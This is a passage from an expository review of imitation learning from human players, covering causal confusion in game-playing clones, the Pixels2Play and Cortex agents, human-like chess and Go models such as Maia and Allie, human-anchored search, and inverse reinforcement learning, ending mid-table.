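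To test this in games, de Haan and colleagues modified Pong, Enduro and UpNDown so that a corner of the screen showed a number representing the previous action. The demonstrations were computer-generated, and all the agents predicted held-out examples almost perfectly. Agents that saw the number needed far more data to play as well as those that didn't, or never matched them. In Pong, the agent that saw the number earned less reward despite its lower prediction loss.

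The same pattern appears without an artificial clue. De Haan and colleagues reproduce another group's results for two agents driving in Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which saw the car's recent path. The agent that saw the path predicted held-out driving better, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average).

Their remedy is to experiment. They describe each Pong screen with 30 numbers and train one network that can work with any subset of them, which gives about a billion possible policies. Then they let a sample of these policies play and use the scores to estimate which numbers matter. The resulting agent relied on the numbers that encoded the ball and the paddles and ignored those that encoded the printed action. It played about as well as an agent that had never seen the printed action. Because the method uses the game's score,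 it finds the inputs that help to win, which may not be the ones a particular player used.

Recordings of where people look give more direct evidence about the player. A person has no reason to look at a printed record of her last action. In *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020), training with players' gaze outperformed plain cloning by 571% when past actions were printed on the game screen. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze for the same purpose in Atari games and driving.

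### Repeating the last action

An agent that sees two successive frames can often work out what the player just did, even if the action isn't shown on the screen. Players mostly keep doing what they were doing, so the agent can use the previous action to predict the next one.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at a red light. The driver brakes for 100 steps and then accelerates for 100. A policy that repeats the previous action correctly predicts what the driver does at 198 of the 199 steps after the first. It is wrong only when the light turns green, but in a real car it would keep repeating its own braking and wait at the junction forever.

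Wen and colleagues looked for this habit in clones of six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. The clone's actions were always easier to predict than the expert's. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The more predictable clones also earned less reward, and some clones of a running robot never started to move. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the policy against a second network, which was trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal activity. They let the policy keep the information that the previous action shares with the next one, since predicting the next action well requires it.

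In both kinds of failure, the agent has learned a different rule from the player's. In the first, it brakes because a light is on, when the driver was braking for a pedestrian. In the second, the driver sets off because the signal changed, but the agent continues because it was already moving. The two rules give nearly the same predictions in the recordings, so a low loss doesn't show which one the agent has learned. Changing one part of the scene can reveal the difference. If the brake light comes on when the road is empty, the agent stops and the driver does not.

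### Pixels2Play

One possible solution is more data and larger networks. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Pixels2Play, a family of agents that play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers recorded over 8,300 hours of play by experienced players in more than 40 games, at 20 frames a second, and trained models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

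Yue and colleagues also collected correction data, using a simpler version of DAgger. A person watches the agent play, takes control when it gets stuck, and hands control back once it is in a normal position. The agent trains only on the parts the person played. These corrections make up less than 1% of the data, and they do not report how the agent performs without them.

Each agent sees the last 200 frames, or ten seconds, and the actions taken in them. This can lead to the copying that Wen and colleagues describe, and Yue and colleagues found pronounced causal confusion when they had little data. They kept the past actions because including them made the agents hold keys down for several frames before switching, as people do. These actions come from the player during training but from the agent itself during play, a mismatch that also affects agents trained on players' thoughts.

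An agent can also predict well but play badly because the images it sees during play differ from those it trained on. The agents trained on compressed video but played from uncompressed frames, and the training and playing programs used different functions to shrink the images. People could not see the difference between the two functions, but it contributed to the poor play. Yue and colleagues made the functions identical and added random blur, noise and colour changes to the training images, which narrowed the gap between prediction and play.

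Before turning to games, they studied a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network receives five inputs: whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on in the previous step, and three random numbers. It learns from a driver who always brakes for obstacles and never otherwise. Yue and colleagues measure

c = log p(brake | obstacle, no light) − log p(brake | light, no obstacle)

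The value of c is 2.2 for a network that gives these cases probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and −2.2 for one that reverses them. Networks with more layers reached high values of c sooner. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, although it could have represented the right rule.

No such formula exists for a real game, where nobody has a list of the true causes. Yue and colleagues therefore replace some of the frames with frames from another scene in the same game, leave the past actions unchanged, and measure how much the agent's output changes:

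score = ∑ KL( f(o, a), f(õ, a) )

Here f is the agent's output, o the original frames, õ the altered frames and a the past actions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the agent's only options are "fire" and "hold fire", and the probability it gives "fire" drops from 0.8 before the swap to 0.5 after it, the divergence is 0.19. If the swap doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is 0.

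The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except with only 30 million frames, about 6% of the set used for the comparison. Prediction also improved, and for the largest model, each doubling of the data cut the test loss above an estimated floor by about 15%. No amount of data would lower the loss below that floor.

### Does scale make agents more causal?

In this work, "causal reasoning" means only how strongly the agent's output depends on the frames when its past actions are held fixed. A high score is good evidence that an agent does more than repeat its past actions, and the case that scale helps with this is fairly convincing. But a high score does not show that the agent responds to the right part of the picture. In de Haan and colleagues' example, the brake light is part of the picture, so an agent that braked in response to the light would change its output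 when the frames changed, and would score well. Yue and colleagues also found that the score kept rising after a model had begun to overfit (fit its training data at the expense of new data).

The toy problem is also easier than a real game because the obstacle is always visible and predicts the braking perfectly. The correct rule therefore also has the lowest loss, and further training should eventually find it. If a player acts on something that is not on the screen, the rule with the lowest loss may well rely on an accompanying clue, and more data would then make the agent more confident in the wrong rule.

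Nor do the four models separate the effect of size from that of depth, which mattered in the toy problem. Yue and colleagues ran each one three times in two simple games that they built for testing:

| Model | Layers | Seconds per lap, hovercraft race | Hits scored minus hits taken, shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 10 | 42 | 24 |
| 300 million | 20 | 37 | 21 |
| 600 million | 9 | 44 | 28 |
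| 1.2 billion | 22 | 37 | 37 |

The two deepest models had the fastest laps, while the shooter results followed size more closely. Three runs are too few to be sure of either pattern.

In the human evaluation, the agents played from nine starting points in Doom, Quake and two Roblox games. Raters watched pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them, and judged which agent behaved more like a person and made more progress. They preferred the largest model. However, the raters were among the paper's authors, they saw only the best of three attempts by each model, and their single choice combined playing like a person with playing well. They also compared the models only with one another, so the evaluation does not test Yue and colleagues' claim that their best model plays at a level competitive with humans.

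Even at this scale, an agent can get better at predicting players without clearly playing better. In a further experiment, Yue and colleagues used an inverse dynamics model to label a set of online videos about ten times as large as their own, and trained a 600-million-parameter agent on it before the usual training. The test loss fell substantially, but raters did not significantly prefer the resulting agent. Yue and colleagues suspect that the extra videos taught it movements that look out of place in the games they tested.

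### Cortex, a small agent for one game

*Cortex* (Malyshau, 2026) took the opposite approach and trained a small network on the Quake part of the Pixels2Play data, about 475 hours. The network has 11 million trainable parameters, plus 29 million in a fixed image encoder. Its input is four frames spanning 0.3 seconds, without any of its past actions. After the encoder had processed the images, training took 3.3 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

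Malyshau tested it in two-minute runs on the first level of Quake, alongside the smallest Pixels2Play model and NitroGen, the agent trained on more than 1,000 games. Fifteen waypoints, numbered from 0 at the start to 14 at the exit, marked progress through the level.

| | Cortex | Pixels2Play, 150 million | NitroGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Levels completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median furthest waypoint | 6 | 1 | 1 |
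| Attempts with at least one kill | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| Deaths | 33 | 0 | 2 |

So a small specialist got further than a general agent with several times as many parameters. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the agents differ in data, inputs and design, and Malyshau did not test the larger Pixels2Play models. Five attempts is also a very small sample. On the game's third level, Pixels2Play survived longer than Cortex and killed more enemies.

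The Pixels2Play agent stood still for up to 34.5 seconds at a time, while Cortex never did so for more than 3.9 seconds. Pixels2Play had access to its past actions and may have fallen into repeating "do nothing", though Malyshau did not test this explanation. When he gave Cortex its previous action as an input, it learned to repeat that action. Randomly hiding the input during half of training made Cortex usable again but did not improve its play overall.

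His other variations show that prediction accuracy is a poor guide to developing an agent. Training for four passes through the same data instead of one raised the accuracy score on held-out recordings from 0.588 to 0.600, but the furthest waypoints reached in four test games went from 6, 4, 4 and 7 to 3, 4, 4 and 4. Four games are too few to prove much, but longer video histories and additional training examples also improved prediction without any clear gain in play.

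Cortex often got stuck facing a nearby wall or water, much as Mario got stuck against his obstacle. The recordings include players close to walls, but they turn in different directions, so the agent has no consistent example to follow. When Malyshau trained more heavily on moments that resembled these failures, deaths over 20 games fell from 15 to 10, but Cortex fought less and sometimes sprinted down corridors. He proposes human corrections as the next step.

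### What the recording leaves out

Sometimes the agent's input does not contain the reason for an action. Wen and colleagues point out that a single camera image does not show how fast the other cars are moving. More frames solve this, but they cannot show what a player remembers from five minutes ago or what she intends to do next. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the brake-light error as another such case, because the hazard causes both the braking and the light, and an agent that cannot identify the hazard has no better clue than the light.

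If half of the players at a fork in a corridor go left, because they remember a locked door on the right, and half go right, an agent that sees only the current frame learns to give each direction a probability of 0.5. If it chooses again at each of the next 20 steps, it has about a two in a million chance of picking the same direction every time, so it wavers at the fork. A player's previous action shows which way she has decided to go. This makes past actions useful despite their risks, and probably explains why the Pixels2Play agents looked more human when they were given them.

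An agent can also play badly because it lacks the player's goal. In one Quake maze, a player has to press three red buttons to open a door. The Pixels2Play agents consistently failed to press all three. Pressing a button takes up very little of a recording, so an agent that walks past one still behaves almost the same as the player in the demonstrations. The agents could already see the buttons, but their success rose substantially when Yue and colleagues gave them the instruction "press the red button".

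Recordings also pair a player's reactions with later frames than the ones that prompted them. People take roughly a quarter of a second to respond to something they see, or about five frames at 20 frames a second. If an opponent appears in frame 100 and the player fires in frame 105, the recording contains five frames with a visible opponent and a player not firing. An agent given one frame at a time cannot distinguish these from the frame in which the player fired. An agent given several frames can learn to fire five frames after an opponent appears, but it then reacts later than it needs to, because it copies the player's delay and adds its own computing time.

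Researchers could try to correct the recordings by matching each action to an earlier frame. Malyshau pairs each frame with the inputs that start one frame later, a gap of at most a tenth of a second. A longer shift would suit reactions better, but players also anticipate. Someone who hears footsteps may fire just as the opponent comes round the corner, and the recording does not show which shots were reactions.

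## How closely can a model match the choices of human chess and Go players?

Chess and Go avoid many of the problems with video game recordings. A list of moves is enough to reconstruct every position, both players see the whole board, and each move is matched to the right position however slowly the player reacts. Games are also plentiful. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) reports about 5.2 billion public games on the chess website Lichess between 2013 and 2023. Researchers can therefore measure quite precisely how well a model predicts people's moves. They usually report *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a model's top prediction is the move the person played.

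### From AlphaGo to Maia

To build AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind first trained a 13-layer network to predict strong players' next moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions kept out of training, the network's top choice matched the player's move 57.0% of the time. An earlier 12-layer network had matched 55% of professionals' moves and, without any search, had beaten GnuGo, a traditional Go program, in 97% of games.

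AlphaGo's developers then used reinforcement learning to strengthen the network, trained a second network to estimate who would win, and combined the two in a search. The finished program used what it had learned from people to decide which continuations to examine, but chose its moves to win.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine chess networks meant to play like humans of different strengths. A player's *Elo rating* measures playing strength and is computed from results against other rated players. Beginners have ratings of around 500 and the best professionals around 3000. If two players' ratings differ by d, the stronger player should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points on average, which is 64% for a difference of 100.

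Each Maia network covers a band of 100 rating points, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. It trained on about 12 million Lichess games in which both players were in its band, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022). To play, it processes the position once and gives each move a probability, without examining continuations. At a rating of 1100, Maia matched more than 50% of human moves, compared with about 35% for Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The gap narrows at higher ratings, where people more often play the move an engine would choose.

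Maia can play better than the players it learned from. The network trained on players rated 1100 has reached a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to averaging, which removes mistakes that only some players make. If four out of ten players find the right move and the other six each make a different mistake, the right move is still the most popular. An agent that always plays its top prediction will therefore find it, even though most of the players did not.

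At the top of the range, by contrast, the 1900 network plays clearly worse than the people it learned from, except in the fastest games, where players have little time to plan. Because it doesn't search, it probably can't reproduce the moves they find by calculating.

### Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3

Maia's nine networks are not trained to agree with one another, so predictions could jump back and forth between neighbouring networks. This would be a problem for a coach who might want to know at what rating players stop falling for a trap. In *Maia-2* (2024), Zhenwei Tang and colleagues replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. They trained it on 169 million games and tested both the accuracy of its predictions and their coherence across skill levels.

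*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network that processes a chess game much as a language model processes a sentence. Its vocabulary consists of the 1,968 possible moves, each written as a starting and a finishing square, plus entries for resignation and information about the game. Zhang and colleagues started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and trained Allie on 91 million games.

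Allie receives each player's rating as a mixture of two learned lists of numbers, one standing for a rating of 500 and the other for 3000:

e = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − rating) / 2500

A player rated 1500 gets a mixture of 60% weak and 40% strong. This lets the network use what it learns about players rated 1490 to predict players rated 1500, even if it has seen few games at exactly 1500.

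Maia-3, from May 2026, is the most recent of these models. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its network, which is designed around the 64 squares of the board. The network learns which squares are relevant to each other, and this can change with the position. For example, a bishop can travel between opposite corners in one move if nothing is in the way, even though no two squares are farther apart.

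Monroe and colleagues compared the models on a shared set of positions:

| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier positions or moves | Searches | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest to the player's rating) | 92 million | No | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
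| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | Yes | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | Yes | No | 57.1% |

The margin of error is about 0.1 points, so even the small differences are probably real. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a general language model, the moves as text, it scored 53.7% on the same positions, higher than both Maia and Maia-2. As far as the researchers know, nobody had trained GPT-3.5 specifically to play chess.

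Zhang and colleagues had built the test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, usually with three to five minutes per player for the whole game. They chose games so that all skill levels were about equally common. They left out each player's first five moves, which a model can memorise, and positions in which a player had less than 30 seconds left, because people then move almost at random. The accuracies therefore apply to fast online chess after the opening and before players run short of time, and they might be quite different for slow tournament games.

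The comparison tests Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same positions, but the two models had different training data. Maia-2 trained on games from 2013 to 2023, which may include some of the test games. Maia-3 trained on games from 2023 to 2025.

### What earlier moves add

The moves that led to a chess position help to predict what a person will play next, although they are of little use to a program looking for the best move, because the board shows almost everything the rules require. The small version of Maia-3 scored 54.0% when given only the current position and 55.4% when also given the previous seven, which cover three or four moves by each player. Giving it the previous 31 brought no further improvement.

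The last few moves may show which plan a player is following. Monroe and colleagues also suggest that earlier moves give information about the player. They found that move history helped predict moves most at low ratings, where players are less consistent.

The agents in the previous section that saw past actions often learned to repeat them. This is less of a danger in chess, where repeating a move is usually impossible or pointless. But a model could still learn to continue a plan without representing the reason for it, and doing so would raise its move-matching accuracy.

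### Why accuracy cannot reach 100%

Even a model with perfect knowledge of how often people choose each move would make wrong predictions. Its best strategy is to name the most popular move every time, which gives an accuracy of

A = average over positions of maxₐ p(a | position)

Here p(a | position) is the share of people who play move a. Suppose that 95% of players choose the most common move in one position, 50% in a second, and 35% in a third. A perfect model would average 60% accuracy across the three. Information about the player or about earlier moves can raise this ceiling, but the same person may choose differently on another day.

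Nobody knows the highest accuracy a model could reach, because most positions after the opening occur only once, so we can't see how a hundred players would have moved in the same position. Monroe and colleagues think models are already close to the limit at low and intermediate ratings, where accuracy levels off at around 50%. They expect more room for improvement with strong players, whose moves are more consistent but require a more sophisticated model to predict. Maia-3's results fit this view. Its advantage over earlier models without search rises to as much as 5 percentage points for very strong players, and enlarging the network helps several times more with strong players than with weak ones.

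Accuracy also depends only on the model's top move. Siu and Istead add a measure called expected accuracy, the average probability that a model gives to the move the person played. This uses more of the prediction, but like move matching, it still rewards a model for being certain of the most popular move.

The log-probability loss used in training does not have this fault. The small version of Maia-3 has an average loss of 1.387 per move. Since exp(1.387) is about 4, the model is typically as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves.

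Percentages from different tests are even harder to compare. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) report a 25% improvement over Maia in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. To represent what players may be thinking about, they wrote small programs that track textbook principles, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and trained simple classifiers on the results. But the work covers only openings, and the classifiers predict whether somebody played a given move, using data with equal numbers of played and unplayed moves. Random guessing would be right half the time on such data, but only about 3% of the time when picking one move out of 30.

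### Thinking time and resignation

One part of Allie's network estimates how many seconds a person would think before the next move. Allie also predicts resignations and can resign a game itself.

Its predicted times correlate with the real ones at 0.697, so they account for about half of the variation (0.697² = 0.49). They tend to be too short when people think for a long time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large majority of blitz moves that take under five seconds. Training on squared error also pushes the model toward an average, as it did with the agent that steered into the pillar. If 80% of people moved after 2 seconds in some position and 20% after 20 seconds, the prediction with the lowest squared error would be 5.6 seconds, which doesn't match either group.

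Allie resigns when it assigns resignation a higher probability than any legal move and also predicts a loss. It did so in 86.4% of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player continued. The second figure is a rate per position, so over games of 35 moves it would amount to about one premature resignation in every 29 games.

Allie's third prediction is who will win. It learned to make this prediction only from the results of human games, and it predicted those results about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions. Allie has an advantage in this comparison because it is given the players' ratings. Still, a network trained entirely on human games can supply both the list of plausible moves and the judgement of the resulting positions that a search needs.

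### Human-anchored search

Adding ordinary search to a cloned agent makes it stronger but less human. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that search with the usual engine settings made Maia much worse at predicting people's moves. *Human-anchored search* looks ahead for good moves but is penalised for departing from a model of human play.

Suppose the agent is choosing among moves with estimated values Q(a). The human policy gives each move a probability τ(a), and the agent has to pick its own probabilities π(a). It maximises

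∑ₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ ∑ₐ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the expected value of the agent's move. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and the human one. λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

At the best choice of π, moving a little probability from one move to another must gain nothing. This requires Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) to be equal to the same constant, k, for every move. Rearranging gives log(π(a)/τ(a)) = (Q(a) − k)/λ, and therefore

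π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a)/λ )

The sign ∝ means that the agent divides these numbers by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here is an example with three moves, in which people prefer the worst move and rarely find the best:

| Move | Human policy τ | Value Q | Agent with λ = 1 | Agent with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

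With λ = 1, the weights before division are 0.6 × e^0.2 = 0.73, 0.3 × e^0.5 = 0.49 and 0.1 × e^0.9 = 0.25. The agent still plays much as people do, and its average value rises only from 0.36 to 0.42. With λ = 0.1, the average rises to 0.88, but the agent nearly always plays a move that one person in ten would choose. A very large λ reproduces the human policy, and a λ close to zero makes the agent play the best move. A move with zero probability under the human policy stays at zero however small λ is.

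For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaGo, which comes close to solving a similar problem. The program builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here n(a) is the number of times the program has tried move a, and N is the total for all moves. The second term favours moves that people like and shrinks as the program tries them. When the program reaches a new position, the network estimates who is likely to win, and the program uses that estimate to update the values along the path. Each such pass is called a playout. After a fixed number of playouts, each move's probability is its share of the visits. The constant c has the same role as λ, so a large c keeps the agent close to human play.

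Tree search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its solution differs somewhat. In the example above, the probabilities for λ = 0.1 would be 0.08, 0.07 and 0.84, so the popular move A keeps more of its probability. Jacob and colleagues used the exponential formula itself for the board game Diplomacy, where players move simultaneously, and found that the exact form of the penalty mattered less than having one. The Diplomacy agent Cicero later built on their work.

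### Search improves prediction as well as strength

Jacob and colleagues added 50 playouts to three of the Maia networks and to a Go network that they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. They tried five values of c from 0.5 to 10:

| Players predicted | Network alone | With search, best c | With search, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
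| Chess, 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A small amount of search made the agents both stronger and better at predicting human moves, even though pure imitation had seemed the best way to predict them. At some settings, the searching agent won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and also matched human moves more often. When the anchor was too weak, accuracy at predicting human moves fell below that of the network alone in every case.

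The improvement for players rated 1100 is close to the margin of error, while the improvement at 1900 is clear. This would be expected if stronger players look further ahead, but it does not prove that they do so in a similar way to the program. Jacob and colleagues also found that search improved a network's predictions most when the players were stronger than those in its training data. Search may simply be shifting the network's predictions toward better moves.

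### Allie searches longer when people would think longer

People do not spend the same effort on every move, so Zhang and colleagues made Allie's search depend on its predicted thinking time t:

number of playouts = c × t, rounded down

Here c is a different constant, set so that the average was 50 playouts. If c were 10 playouts per second, Allie would use 10 playouts when it predicted that a person would move after one second and 200 when it predicted 20 seconds.

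They then let people on Lichess play against several versions, and collected 7,483 games with 2,412 players. Allie tried to match each opponent's strength. For each group of opponents, the researchers compared its results with the rating that would produce them:

| Version | Average rating gap | Largest gap | Performance against players at 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
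| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie, 50 playouts every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

With a rating gap of 49 points, the stronger side should score about 57%, close to an even match. Without search, Allie scored only 11% against players above 2400. Search made it stronger, and concentrating the same number of playouts on positions where people would think longest improved its results further against the strongest opponents.

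But the two kinds of search predicted human moves equally well, each with 55.9% accuracy. Distributing effort as people do made Allie a better opponent for experts but did not make its choices measurably more human overall. Compared with the version without search, adaptive search improved move matching only for players rated about 2300 and above.

### The best predictor in the comparison does not search

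Maia-3, the best predictor, matches more human moves than Allie does with search, even though people look ahead and Maia-3 examines no continuations. This is partly because the test uses blitz games, in which people make many of their moves within a few seconds and rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns.

A large network can also learn the usual results of looking ahead without explicit search. If players rated 1800 nearly always see a certain two-move tactic, the network can learn to associate the pattern on the board with the move they play. Extra network size and explicit search both help most with strong players, which suggests that their benefits partly overlap. The network might also carry out something like a search in its layers, but researchers would have to study its internal computations to find out.

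*Matilda* (Carlson, July 2026) tested whether search could still improve Maia-3's predictions. Matilda uses a medium-sized version of Maia-3 to propose 16 moves, which nearly always include the one the person played. Stockfish then scores each move, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. Accuracy in predicting the moves of blitz players rated above 3000 rose from 60.1% to 66.1%, but there was hardly any gain for players rated between 2500 and 2800.

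Carlson also trained otherwise identical models without the engine scores, and the comparison indicates that the improvement came from the scores rather than from extra training on strong players. The improvement was greatest where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactically flawed move that the player had avoided. A similar experiment in Go showed the same pattern. Carlson concludes that Maia-3 captures what experts recognise and that the engine scores add what experts calculate.

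That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The model can use the engine's scores to identify good moves, and players above 3000 usually play good moves, whether they find them by calculation or by recognition. The test also included only 105 such players. Most of the data from accounts at this level was discarded because it came from chess programs or from accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Any undetected cheats left in the data would make engine scores look more useful for predicting people than they are.

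So a model's accuracy is weak evidence about whether people search. Maia-3 could match most of a player's moves because it has learned which moves calculation usually leads to, and Matilda could match more by using an engine that calculates far beyond any human. Neither result shows which continuations the player considered.

### Models of individual players

The models discussed so far predict the moves of a typical player with a given rating. McIlroy-Young and colleagues later trained copies of Maia further, each on one person's games. Carlson reports that this improved move matching by 4 to 5 points but required at least 5,000 games per player. With about 1,000 games, the ordinary Maia was often better. Individual style is still fairly distinctive, since another model by McIlroy-Young and colleagues could reliably identify players from a few games.

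A more recent method, Maia4All, needs only about 20 games from a new player. It first learns the styles of a pool of other players from about 2,500 games each. A network then finds which of these players the new player resembles and uses their styles as a starting point for further training. The 20 games therefore only have to show how the new player differs from players the model has already trained on.

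Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried to copy 16 famous players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They kept Maia-2 fixed and trained only a short list of numbers for each player. This raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%, but adding 100 playouts of search lowered it to 26.3%.

They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure of style because it punishes natural variation. Their alternative places every move on a two-dimensional map, so that similar changes to the board lie close together, and divides the map into 225 cells. They then compare how often the player and the model land in each cell, on a scale from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for no overlap:

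| Compared with the player's training games | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| The same player's other games | 0.046 |
| Maia-2 | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the player | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 0.101 |

On this scale, search makes the model more like the player. The measure distinguishes individuals, since games by the same player never differed by more than 0.069, while games by two different players always differed by at least 0.101. But it ignores whether the model made the right kind of move in the right position, so a model could make each kind of move as often as the player does and still choose the wrong kind in every position.

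Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search may only be spreading the moves more evenly over the map. Accuracy also fell by 19 points, whereas in Jacob and colleagues' chess tests it fell by less than 4 even with the weakest anchor. The cause is probably something about this particular search, perhaps how well Maia-2 judges master games.

### The tests of errors and timing

The first section proposed testing whether an agent makes the same kinds of error as a person and slows down on the same decisions. Maia and its successors reproduce many human mistakes in ordinary positions, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a model to predict when people would make mistakes. Human errors are therefore partly predictable, but because the models learned these errors from human play, reproducing them is weak evidence that they choose moves the way people do.

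Their other errors look less human. Zhang and colleagues observe that models without search lose pieces in ways that strong players do not. People who played against Allie complained repeatedly of blunders late in the game, even though its move-matching accuracy rises towards the end. Both can be true because accuracy counts every mismatch equally, even a blunder that decides the game. The players also knew they were facing a program, which may have made them quicker to notice its mistakes.

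Positions unlike those in human games reveal more about what a model has learned. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on games made of random legal moves. Its top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time overall, so it has learned more than a list of common positions. But when its king was in check, 3.4% of its top choices were illegal. An experienced player who checks whether the king is safe would very rarely make this error, however strange the position.

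Allie predicts human thinking time well, but it copies the length of people's pauses just as it copies their moves. The amount of computation in its adaptive search also follows human thinking time, but only because Zhang and colleagues programmed it to. A better test of whether an agent thinks like people would give it no information about human timing, let it search until it was confident in a move, and then compare how long it searched with how long people thought. Players noticed that Allie sometimes took a long time to move when there was only one reasonable option. An agent that stopped searching once it was confident could move almost immediately in such a position.

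## Can a player's reasoning be worked out from the moves alone?

Even a complete record of a player's moves fits more than one explanation of how the player chose them. For example, a chess program called a two-move searcher considers each of its moves and each possible reply, then picks the move that leaves it with the most material after the opponent's best reply. A second program, a look-up table, stores the searcher's choices in 10,000 positions. In any other position, it plays the move stored for the most similar one.

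The two programs choose the same move in all 10,000 positions, so those moves can't be used to tell them apart. They differ in a new position, where an enemy knight has shifted by one square and can now take the queen if the queen captures a pawn. The searcher leaves the pawn alone, while the table looks up a nearly identical position in its memory and captures the pawn.

A complete table of moves would pass this test too. Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a small file can hold a move for each, and nobody could tell from the games whether a program was using that file or searching. There is good reason to think that nobody plays chess from a complete table, since it has too many positions for any memory to hold, but that reason comes from the limits of memory rather than from anyone's moves.

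Even in chess, some processes are impossible to tell apart by their moves. With 30 moves available to each side, a full two-move search examines 900 positions. A searcher with a shortcut abandons a move as soon as one reply shows that it is no better than a move already examined. If this searcher starts with the best move and always looks at the strongest reply first, it examines 30 replies to the first move and one to each of the other 29, for a total of 59 positions. Both searchers choose the same move in every position. They differ only at Marr's middle level, the steps between input and output.

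### Inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers have mostly asked the narrower question of whether moves reveal a player's goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. It starts with a policy, or recordings of it, and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy.

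Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a player who always acts optimally. Let Q_R(s, a) be the total reward the player can expect after taking action a in situation s and playing perfectly from then on. A reward R fits the player's policy π if

Q_R(s, π(s)) ≥ Q_R(s, a) for every situation s and action a

Many rewards meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes all actions equally good. Of the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell chose one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That makes the problem quick to solve, but there is no particular reason why a person's actual goals should have the widest margin.

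People don't act optimally either. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave every path a probability:

P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z

Here f counts the features of a path, such as coins collected and enemies met, θ holds a weight for each feature, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same reward are equally likely, and probability rises exponentially with reward. Training raises a feature's weight if the player's paths contain more of it on average than the model's paths, and stops when the averages match. Many distributions over paths would match them, and this one adds the least preference beyond what the averages require.

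Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used in training, 78.8% of the model's most likely route, by distance, matched the driver's, compared with 72.4% of a route chosen by estimated travel time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a later version of the method the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

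Once the averages match, the model does as well as the player by the player's own standards, whatever weights the player really has. This is convenient for imitation but unhelpful for anyone who wants to know the weights. For example, imagine a fork where the left route has three coins and one enemy, and the right route has one coin and no enemies. A player goes left 73% of the time. In the model, this means that the left route is worth 1 more than the right, so 2c − e = 1, where c is the value of a coin and e is the cost of an enemy. At least three kinds of player fit:

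| Player | c | e | Goes left at the fork | Takes a lone coin guarded by one enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
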